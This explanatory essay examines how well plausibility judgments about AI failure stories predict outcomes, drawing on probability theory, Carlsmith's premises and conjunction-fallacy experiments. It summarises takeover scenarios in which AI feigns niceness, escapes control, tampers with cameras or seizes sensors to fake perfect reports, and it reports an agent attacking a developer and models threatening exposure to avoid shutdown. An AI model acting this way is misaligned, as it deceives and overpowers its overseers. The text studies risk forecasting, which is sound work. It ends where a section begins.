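# How Well Do Judgments of Plausibility About AI Failure Stories Predict What Happens?

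## What counts as an AI failure story, and how a judgment about one can be tested

An AI failure story is a step-by-step account of how artificial intelligence comes to cause serious harm. Researchers also call it a risk scenario or a threat model. Many people judge the danger of AI by these stories, worrying more when they find one believable and less when they find a flaw in it. This makes sense only if the stories people find believable come true more often than the ones they dismiss, which is a factual question that someone could in principle check.

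One well-known AI failure story is the sudden takeover by a single system that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace sets out its four phases in a reading guide, *Superintelligence 8*. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that grows steadily more helpful at improving itself. Second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities increase rapidly. Third, it prepares covertly, working out a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and, if need be, escaping from human control. Fourth, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, criticises the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer facing humanity to a human facing a mouse,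 but Davis asks whether an elephant facing a mouse might be a closer comparison.

In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), describes a gradual loss of human influence and argues that a sudden takeover is probably the wrong picture. Machine learning, which shapes software by trial and error, works best on goals that someone can measure quickly. It is easier, for example, to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and to raise people's wealth on paper than to give them real control over resources. As companies, police forces and legislatures hand more of their work to such systems, the measurements keep improving while the things people cared about are lost, and human reasoning gradually has less influence over what happens. The essay's second part describes a more violent failure,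 in which some systems seek influence, make themselves useful for as long as that serves their aims, and then fail together during a war or some other crisis.

In 2021 researchers began to publish failure stories as a deliberate method. In *My research methodology*, Christiano described inventing a way of training AI, then trying to invent a story in which that training produces a system that deceives its operators and resists correction. If even one such story is plausible, the researcher starts over. Other people wrote stories to find out what they believed. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) invited participants to write future histories, criticise the implausible parts of each other's drafts, and revise them. By September the collection had become confusing enough that Clarke and Martin (2021) set out to sort it in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*.

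### Possible, plausible, probable

*Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility* (van der Helm, 2006) observes that professional futurists often use those three terms interchangeably. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann puts them in order in *(Im)Plausibility2*. He starts with logical possibility, which covers anything free of contradiction, including a mountain of gold the size of Manhattan. Next come things the laws of nature allow, then things human technology could manage, and then things that are feasible given existing money, law and infrastructure. A plausible scenario is a feasible one that people can picture without much effort, so its arrival would not greatly surprise them. Public transport by horse-drawn bus is feasible, since it once existed, but it is not plausible today. Probability comes after plausibility, when somebody attaches a measure of likelihood.

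Plausibility is how believable and coherent a story seems to a person. Probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an event is and, unlike plausibility, it has to follow the rules of probability theory.

Christiano sets the bar for "plausible" lower than Nordmann does. In one of his stories, an AI chooses actions that it predicts will produce camera footage human raters like. The AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that tampers with the cameras so that the footage looks better than any real future could. Christiano thought this pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. For his purposes, it counted as plausible simply because it contradicted nothing he knew about the world. That is a sensible standard for an engineer who wants a method that holds up in the worst case, but it is much too weak for forecasting.

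The check can rule out a story. Another of Christiano's stories featured an AI that simulated the world at the level of atoms, which proved implausible because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. Christiano then gave the imaginary AI a coarser model of the world, which made the story plausible again.

A story can pass every check of this kind and still be unlikely to come true. In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (April 2021), automated factories, investors and armies grow too complicated for humans to follow. People respond sensibly by adding auditors, cameras and sensors, and by training the machines never to let anything go wrong that would show up in a report. Eventually the machines seize the sensors, and the reports stay perfect while the humans are dead or powerless. Each step follows from the one before. Yet Christiano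 placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his own expectations on each of three counts: how hard alignment turns out to be, how competently society copes, and how bad the result is. By the conjunction rule, a story that needs all three is at most as probable as the least likely of them. He had already written in 2019 that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely".

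Events that people judged unrealistic also happen. In April 2001 planners for the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered and rejected a proposal from officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) for an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hits the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *Military Mulled Terror Plane Drill*. An e-mail attributed to a former NORAD officer said the Joint Chiefs rejected the idea because they found it unrealistic. Five months later hijackers flew an airliner into the Pentagon.

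The e-mail is weak evidence of what the planners thought, and others in the military clearly took the idea seriously. The Week's *Eerie drills*, citing a USA Today report, says NORAD had spent two years rehearsing for hijackers who fly airliners into American targets, including the World Trade Center in one drill. The hijackers in the drills took off from abroad, while the real ones boarded domestic flights. A single miss also doesn't show that "unrealistic" was a worthless judgment. Showing that would require a list of all the other scenarios the planners rejected, most of which presumably never happened.

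AI failure stories have a further complication, which Nordmann calls plausibility squared. Readers of a story set in a changed future must judge both whether that future will arrive and whether the events make sense inside it. In *What failure looks like*, generals who command largely automated armies issue an order and find it ignored. A reader may find that believable in a world of automated armies and still doubt that such a world is coming. Nordmann holds that no method of foresight can settle these double judgments as they stand. He proposes reducing them to claims about trends already under way, and thinks many would not survive the reduction.

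### When plausibility counts as evidence

A verdict of "plausible" is evidence about the future if people give it more often to stories that come true than to stories that don't. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more often a sign like this appears when a claim is true than when it is false. How much the verdict should change anyone's estimate also depends on the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen in general.

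Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges sort 100 failure stories into plausible and implausible, and that 10 of the stories later come true.

| | Came true | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges said "plausible" | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| Judges said "implausible" | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The judges called 8 of the 10 true stories plausible, a rate of 0.8, and 36 of the 90 false ones, a rate of 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2. Before the judges rate a story, the odds that it comes true are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 2 gives odds of 2 to 9, or a probability of 2/11, about 18%. This matches the table, where 8 of the 44 stories judged plausible came true. The judges' approval therefore raises the probability from 10% to 18%, so a story they call plausible will still most likely not happen.

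The judges' disapproval is more informative than their approval. Only 2 of the 56 stories they called implausible came true, a rate of under 4%, compared with 10% for all the stories. But those 2 were among only ten disasters in total, so the judges had dismissed a fifth of the disasters that happened, as happened with the Pentagon attack.

The chance that a story judged plausible comes true depends as much on the base rate as on the judges. If one story in 1,000 comes true instead of one in ten, the same ratio of 2 raises a story's chance from 0.1% to 0.2%. The ratio is also uncertain when the sample is small. If the judges had missed one more of the ten true stories, the ratio would have dropped from 2 to 1.75.

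If the judges are more generous, they might call all 10 of the true stories plausible, along with 85 of the 90 false ones. They could then claim to have foreseen every disaster, but the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.06, so a verdict of "plausible" raises the chance that a story is true only from 10% to 10.5%. If they call every story plausible, the ratio is exactly 1 and the verdict carries no information.

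There is reason to expect AI failure stories to drift in this direction. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) asks writers to draft a future history, invite comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat until "realism critiques subside". This is a good way to clarify one's thinking, but it produces awkward test material because it removes the differences a judge would need. After enough rounds, the stories that will never happen read as smoothly as any that will. Christiano's repair of the atom-by-atom story is a small example. Researchers could learn more from stories that no amount of revision can make realistic, if someone keeps a list of them.

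### Scoring judges who give numbers

Judges reveal more about their skill when they state probabilities instead of answering yes or no. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about a fifth of the events to which a well-calibrated judge gives 20% occur. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A judge can have one without the other. Someone who gives 10% to each of the 100 stories above is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the ten true stories from the rest. If the same judge instead gave 51% to the true stories and 49% to the others, the judge would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated.

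The Brier score combines the two skills in one number. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For two forecasts:

- 0.8 for an event that happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- 0.3 for an event that does not happen: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The score is the average, 0.065. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

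On the same 100 stories, a judge who knows only the base rate and gives every story a 10% chance scores 0.090. A judge who sorts the stories as in the table, and gives the plausible ones 18% and the others 3.6%, scores about 0.085, which is a small improvement. A third judge sorts the stories just as well but mistakes plausibility for probability, giving the plausible ones 80% and the others 5%. That judge scores 0.253, slightly worse than giving every story 50%.

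The Brier score has a weakness when disasters are rare. A judge who assigns 0% to all 100 stories misses all ten that come true, yet scores 0.100, only slightly worse than the judge who knew the base rate. The score also penalizes a missed catastrophe no more than a missed nuisance.

### The gravest stories have no outcome yet

All of these calculations require known outcomes. Forecasters call a question resolved when its answer is known, so that forecasts of it can be scored. Failure stories are hard to turn into questions that can be resolved.

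One difficulty is deciding what would count as a story coming true. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021), Andrew Critch told a story of automated companies that trade with one another until humans have no part in the economy and eventually nothing to live on. He then retold it with engineers losing their jobs before managers instead of after them, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed by the companies. Critch argued that competitive pressure leads to the same end whoever takes each step. If events followed the engineers-first version, a strict scorer would mark the managers-first version false and a lenient one would mark it true. The same problem arises with the story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, in which a superintelligent AI releases a virus that causes cancers humanity will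 need the AI's help with. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they offer this as one possible scenario, so a reader who finds the virus far-fetched has not yet addressed their wider claim.

A real incident from 2026 shows the same ambiguity. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reported that an AI agent published an attack on the software developer Scott Shambaugh after he turned down its code. In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Shambaugh connected the attack with tests at the AI company Anthropic, in which models had threatened to expose secrets to avoid being shut down. He wrote that Anthropic had called those scenarios "contrived and extremely unlikely" and that the threat was no longer theoretical. The scenario came true if it is read broadly, as a story about AI agents that turn on people who stand in their way, but not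 if it is read as a story about blackmail to escape a shutdown, because publishing an insult is not blackmail and nobody was about to switch the agent off for good.

Stories with dated steps are easier to test, and their early steps can be checked within a few years, as with the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. A fair test still compares them with other forecasts. When Kokotajlo published the year-by-year story *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, he fully expected the world to diverge from it quickly. He asked anyone who thought the divergence reflected badly on his judgment to produce their own equally detailed and more accurate story from 2021.

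Judgments about extinction stories cannot be scored, because nobody would be left to record that one had come true. Any record that survives will show a base rate of zero, whatever the danger was. Gradual stories may have no clear moment of resolution. Christiano suggests that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". A story may also frighten people into preventing the disaster, which would make the judges who found it plausible look wrong. Experts disagree, and did so widely in a 2020 survey of researchers. At least some of them must be badly wrong, but no event has yet shown which.

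The remaining tests are indirect. Researchers can score the same people on questions that have resolved, check the early steps of long stories, compare predicted failures with the smaller ones on record, or run experiments on what makes a story feel likely. Each of these requires extrapolating from resolved questions to unresolved ones. Someone who is good at forecasting next year's test scores for AI models may have no special skill at judging a takeover story, and the base rate among minor failures may not hold for far more capable systems.

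## What probability theory says about detailed stories

Nobody has to wait for an outcome to check whether the probability a person gives a failure story fits the probabilities the same person gives its steps. The conjunction rule sets a ceiling:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, because every future that contains both A and B is also a future that contains A. The chain rule gives the exact value:

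P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Here P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A happens. In a longer story, each new step multiplies the story's probability by the probability of that step given all the earlier ones.

If a story has five steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader can reasonably judge every step likely and still expect the story not to happen. For the whole story to be 80% likely, each step would have to be about 96% likely.

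The condition "once the earlier ones have happened" matters because, if 80% were instead the probability of each step considered separately, the whole story could have any probability from 0% to 80%. It would be 80% if one underlying cause made all five steps happen or fail together, and 0% if exactly one step failed in every possible future.

A harm can be much more likely than any single route to it. Suppose ten independent routes lead to the same harm, each with a probability of 3%. The chance that none of them happens is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, which leaves about a 26% chance of the harm. A sceptic could have good reason to dismiss each of the ten stories and still face a one-in-four chance that the harm occurs. If the routes are not independent, the total could be as high as 30%, when no two can occur together, or as low as 3%, when a single cause sets off either all ten or none.

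*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the usual names for the two patterns. In a conjunctive argument, the catastrophe occurs only if several conditions all hold, while in a disjunctive argument any one of them is enough. Much of the dispute over the probability of AI catastrophe is about which pattern fits.

### The burden of each detail

The best-known warning against detailed futures is an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. As Yudkowsky argued in *Burdensome Details* (2007):

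1. Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable, and usually makes it less so.
2. People judge a prediction by how typical it seems of whatever would bring it about, and they average the plausibility of its parts when they should be multiplying.
3. A detail can therefore make a prediction more convincing while making it less probable.
4. Futurists can use this, knowingly or not, to sell a bundle of unsupported claims with a few strong ones at the centre.
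5. Readers should therefore take the bundle apart and ask of each detail how anyone knows it.

His example for the last step is a forecast in which China rejects a nanotechnology treaty, an arms race follows, and humanity descends into war. Even a reader who finds the arms race believable should ask how the forecaster knows the country will be China.

The first premise is a theorem, but it applies only when comparing a story with its own parts. A long story can still be more probable than a short one about something else. For example, a page-long account of an ordinary software outage may well be more probable than the three-word story "AI kills everyone". The second premise is a psychological claim, which Yudkowsky bases on experiments from the early 1980s in which people rated a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts.

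To show how much details matter, Yudkowsky suggests measuring a prediction's "absurdity" in bits, where each bit halves the probability. In one of the experiments, people judged whether President Reagan would support unwed mothers and also cut aid to local governments. If the cut counts for 1 bit and the support for 4, the pair counts for 5 bits, a probability of 1 in 32. This sum is correct only if the bits for the second event measure how surprising it would be if the first had happened. One commenter on the essay thought Reagan might have supported unwed mothers as part of a deal to reduce spending. In that case, the cut would add almost no bits to those for the support, though the pair could still never be more probable than the support alone.

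Some details make readers aware of possibilities they hadn't considered. In another of the experiments, forecasters gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break between the superpowers than a separate group gave to the break alone. The commenter Nick Tarleton imagined a case in which nobody had thought of an invasion until the question mentioned it, and everyone then saw it was fairly likely. In that case, the forecasters who read about Poland would have been right to give the higher number, and the others would have underestimated the break because they hadn't thought of an invasion. Similarly, a reader who learns of a new route to disaster from a failure story should raise their estimate for disaster in general to at least their estimate for that route.

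### "Something like this will happen"

Another commenter, Richard3, objected that people who write detailed futures usually mean that something like the events they describe will occur, not those exact events. *Frankenstein* has practically no chance of happening as written, yet it conveys the danger of reckless experiments to people whom a general warning would not move. On this reading, a story is a sample from a class of futures, and the class can be far more probable than any one member.

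This is a fair account of what many authors intend, but someone has to say how broad the class is. A detail stops mattering when the class includes futures in which that detail differs and the harm still follows. In the nanotechnology forecast, widening "China" to "any major power" makes the country's identity irrelevant, and widening "rejects the treaty" to "no treaty holds, for whatever reason" makes the details of the diplomacy irrelevant. Each widening can remove one probability from the multiplication. If two of the story's five steps have substitutes that are certain to do the same job, and the other three stay at 80% each, the probability rises from 33% to 0.8³, or about 51%.

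If we keep widening the class until it covers any nanotechnological war, however it starts, the story's details no longer matter. But this also removes the steps a reader could have assessed, so the story no longer helps anyone calculate a probability. At most, as one example of the class, it shows that such a war is possible.

Even a hundred failure stories would not show how likely disaster is. If someone could draw futures at random, in proportion to their probability, the share that ended in disaster would estimate the chance of disaster. But people who write failure stories usually start with the disaster and work backwards, and the number of stories they produce depends on their imagination and the time they have.

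*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans into five classes, according to who intended the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Critch and Tsimerman wrote stories for these classes mainly to answer people who respond to warnings about AI with "But how?", and the stories do answer that question. The five classes cover every such event by definition, so they are compatible with any probability, from 0 to 1, that one will happen.

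Broad classes are also of limited use to policymakers. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a remedy for one scenario can make another worse. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies may reduce some dangers, but it makes a concentration of power more likely. Policymakers need to know which kind of disaster is coming, even if the exact sequence of events does not matter.

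### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough attempt to estimate the probability of each step in an AI catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

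| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
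| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he revised the total to more than 10%. Modest changes to the premises' probabilities are enough to produce such an increase. For example, raising the third from 40% to 60% and the fifth from 40% to 55% brings the product to 10.6%.

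He had warned readers not to rely on the figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood. He also worried that the picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions generally turn out wrong.

Commenters on Carlsmith's forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) disagreed about where the burden of proof lies. One objected that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that none will happen, which seemed far too confident. Another replied that "X happens" and "X doesn't happen" are not symmetrical when X is specific, because most specific things never happen. That is a sound starting point for an isolated prediction, but it is weaker if a single cause would bring about several of the steps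 in the story, as the second commenter acknowledged.

The chain rule makes Carlsmith's total consistent with his six inputs, but he had no record of past cases to base those inputs on. The breakdown is more useful when two people disagree about the total, because they can see whether they disagree about the technology, the incentives or the ability of governments to respond.

### Do long chains push estimates too low?

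Nine years after warning readers about details, Yudkowsky criticized the opposite mistake, which he called the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance of passing each one, which multiplies to about 2% overall. Trump had passed four stages when Yudkowsky wrote. At 50% each, the remaining two would have left him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he went on to win it.

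Yudkowsky identified three errors that make such estimates too low. People don't fully assume that the earlier stages happened when they estimate the later ones. For example, anyone who imagines Trump winning the early contests should also imagine having been wrong about him, and so raise the probabilities of the later stages. People also overlook other routes to the same result. Finally, they avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%, so a long enough list of stages will make almost anything look improbable.

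In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, applied the objection to the six premises. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject.

If this bias explained Carlsmith's answer, a shorter chain should have produced a higher probability. Carlsmith had included a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, almost the same as before. But he was deliberately keeping the versions consistent and admitted that he had grown used to thinking in six premises, so this is a weak test. A better test would give the long and short versions to different people.

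Soares's own estimate was lower with six premises than with three, as he had predicted. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick guesses for the six came to 69%, and he concluded that he too had not adjusted his later numbers enough.

That 8-point drift is small compared with the gap between 77% and 5%. Most of the gap comes from two of the three premises. Soares gave 95% to the claim that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and Carlsmith gave it 35%. Soares also gave 95% to the claim that the dangerous systems will then disempower humanity, and Carlsmith gave it 20%. They disagreed partly about whether a serious AI accident would lead governments to act, which changing the number of premises does not resolve. Soares expected governments to squander the warning, as he thought they had with COVID-19. Carlsmith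 pointed to how strongly societies reacted to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. His example was a forecast that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct in that case. If a hidden cause links several steps, he argued, it should be added as a premise. He also doubted that routes outside his six premises accounted for more than half of the risk. If he is right, including them would at most double his 5% estimate.

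A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, who recalled that the top forecasters also multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. Silver's failure with Trump is one conspicuous case, and a fair test of the method would also include the times when someone broke an unlikely event into stages, got a low probability and was right.

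Soares made a better point about which outcome is made to depend on a long list of conditions. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. A cautious person might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not offer the numbers as his own. But someone could find both these numbers and Carlsmith's six reasonable, and so get a 5% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's list and 77.5% from Soares's. Since Soares's list is supposed to cover survival in general, the answers cannot both be right. Carlsmith questioned whether survival requires all three conditions, since people might, for instance, solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. The same question applies to any list of conditions,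 since the result might still happen without one of them.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) lists four ways humanity might survive. Technical obstacles or a ban on research could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Failing that, powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the risk is about 6%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. The calculated risk will be too high if the list leaves out a way to survive.

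Disjunctive arguments, which list several routes to the same outcome, can mislead just as easily. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) claims that an AI able to do science could quickly outperform humans through any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. If any one of them is enough, high confidence in that step is reasonable. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that slightly overestimating each route on a long list produces a large overestimate of the total probability. Few people can tell from reading a story whether its probability is 1% or 3%, yet with ten independent routes, that difference raises the total from about 10% to 26%.

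### When coherence is evidence

If one step in a story makes a later one impossible, the later step's conditional probability is 0, so the whole story's probability is 0 too. The story of the AI that simulated its own world atom by atom failed in this way. But avoiding contradictions is a very easy test to pass. In the discussion of his draft, Carlsmith called strict consistency "too cheap", since it is consistent to say that a man who has always been wrong will be right this time.

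Repeated failure to write a coherent story can also be evidence against the outcome. Carlsmith told Soares that stories in which an AI overpowers humanity become harder to tell without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. Takeover through persuasion or ordinary economic success, for example, takes more explaining. He added that the ways nobody has thought of yet might be the largest category. The difficulty is therefore some evidence against takeover by those slower means, but its strength depends on how well people have searched for ways it could happen.

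As a made-up example, suppose capable writers find a coherent path to 95% of the disasters that later happen and to 80% of those that never do. For a disaster with a base rate of 10%, finding a path raises the probability only to about 12%. Failing to find one lowers it to under 3%, because writers fail four times as often with disasters that never happen than with those that do.

Neither test gives a probability by itself. A story in which nobody has found a contradiction could have any probability above 0, or 0 if it contains a contradiction that nobody has noticed. Estimating a probability from failed attempts requires a base rate and two success rates, which are made up in the example. To measure the success rates, researchers would need a record of attempts to write paths to events that later happened and to events that didn't, including abandoned drafts.

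## Experiments on how stories change probability judgments

Under the conjunction rule, a combination of two events cannot be more probable than either event. Psychologists have tested since the 1970s whether people's judgments follow this rule, and often they don't. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave dozens of problems to more than 3,000 people and found that a detail which makes a description more convincing can also make people judge it more probable.

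Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. Yet 89% of students with no background in statistics ranked it higher, and so did 85% of doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability and decision theory. Judging a combination more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

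Tversky and Kahneman explained the error by representativeness, how well an outcome matches a person's picture of what would produce it. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. When other students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, their average ranks correlated at 0.98 with the average ranks for probability. When the description was only "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

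Representativeness is often a good guide to probability, because common things tend to be typical. It is a poor guide when something is typical but narrowly defined. In one group of Stanford students, most said it was more representative for a woman at their university to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds than to weigh over 135. In another group, most correctly said that more of the women weighed over 135. So people can tell typicality from frequency, at least when asked how many.

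The fallacy persisted across several versions of the Linda problem. When 142 students compared only the two statements, 85% still chose the feminist bank teller. When the researchers reworded the shorter statement to say that Linda might or might not be a feminist, 57% still rated the combination higher. When participants were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the combination. The lowest rate among these results was 36%, from 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated the statements on a scale.

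People who knew the subject made the same error. The researchers asked 103 hospital doctors to rank how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have various symptoms. Shortness of breath is typical in such patients, and partial paralysis is very unusual. Across five problems of this kind, in an average of 91% of rankings, the doctors judged a patient more likely to have both an unusual symptom and a typical one than to have the unusual one.

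### Adding a cause

The details about Linda only describe her, whereas those in a failure story are mostly causes and effects. Tversky and Kahneman also tested details of this kind. Students read about Mr. P., a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction, and ranked possible findings of a police investigation by how likely they were. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the finding included the motive of stopping the employee from talking to the police, 50% did. The longer version is less probable because it excludes killing for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence.

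They found that a motive has this effect when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind unprompted. Writers of AI failure stories look for causes of this kind, because readers who ask how the failure could happen want an explanation they hadn't thought of.

Some results don't fit Yudkowsky's account, in which people average the plausibility of a story's parts. An average always lies between the numbers that go into it, but 48% of 96 Stanford students thought a runner more likely to finish the second half of a mile in under 1:55 *and* the whole mile in under four minutes than to do either one. Each achievement made the other easier to believe. When details clashed, the reverse happened, and people rated "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" below both of its parts. They were responding to how well the details fit together, which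 ratings of the separate parts don't measure.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

Of these experiments, the closest to a test of failure stories used professional forecasters. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off all diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both this and a Russian invasion of Poland would happen that year.

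The forecasters answered on a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Their average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and the break together. These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.

Two other pairs gave smaller differences in the same direction:

| Event in 1983 | Outcome alone | With a cause added |
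|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet break; cause: invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption; cause: dramatic price rise | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people; cause: earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Students answered the flood question. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the gap was smaller for the oil question because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices.

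Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people who read about Poland were drawn towards an easier question, how likely a break would be if the Soviet Union did invade. On this account, the high probability of a break after an invasion raised their estimate for the two events together, so 0.47% is too high. Tarleton's explanation is that Poland reminded forecasters of a danger the others had overlooked, which would make the others' estimate of 0.14% for a break too low. Asking a third group to read about a possible invasion and then judge the break on its own could have helped to separate the two explanations. If the reminder explains the gap, that group should have given at least 0.47%.

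Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios favour outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. This could bias judgments about AI in either direction. People would overestimate the chance that a machine carries out a long plan to take power, but they would underestimate the chance that a careful safety programme, which is also a plan, fails through one of many unlikely oversights.

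### Imagining and explaining

Merely imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this on 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning gave him a better chance than students who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Earlier experiments had shown that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, and psychologists had attributed this to the causal links people build as they explain. Carroll proposed a simpler cause. Picturing an event makes it come to mind more easily, and people take that ease as a sign that the event is likely, a shortcut called the availability heuristic.

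In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found the same effect for events in people's own lives. People who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined themselves enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe later.

Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues described a disease to students and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Imagining the disease made it seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Difficulty recalling examples has a similar effect. People who recalled twelve occasions on which they had been assertive had better evidence of assertiveness than people who recalled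 six, but they judged themselves less assertive because twelve examples were harder to find.

These experiments concerned elections, illness and television, so showing the same effects for AI would require a separate test. If the effects do carry over, readers will tend to underrate dangers that are hard to picture. Christiano's scenario, in which humans gradually lose influence across many institutions, is harder to picture than an AI escaping from a laboratory, and readers may take that difficulty as evidence against it.

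The writers of failure stories may be affected more than their readers. Tešić and Hahn report that research has consistently found that explaining an event increases people's confidence in it. Derek Koehler, who reviewed this research in 1991, attributed the effect to people temporarily assuming that the event will happen in order to explain it, and then seeing how well that assumption accounts for what they know. The assumption changes how they frame the problem, weigh the evidence and look for more of it, in ways that favor the assumed event over other possibilities. On Koehler's account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

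Exercises like Kokotajlo's workshop, where people wrote future histories partly to find out what they believed, may change those beliefs, because writers spend several days making one future coherent. Writers could check for this by recording a probability before they start and comparing it with the one they give at the end, although a rise might also reflect something they learned.

### Listing the ways

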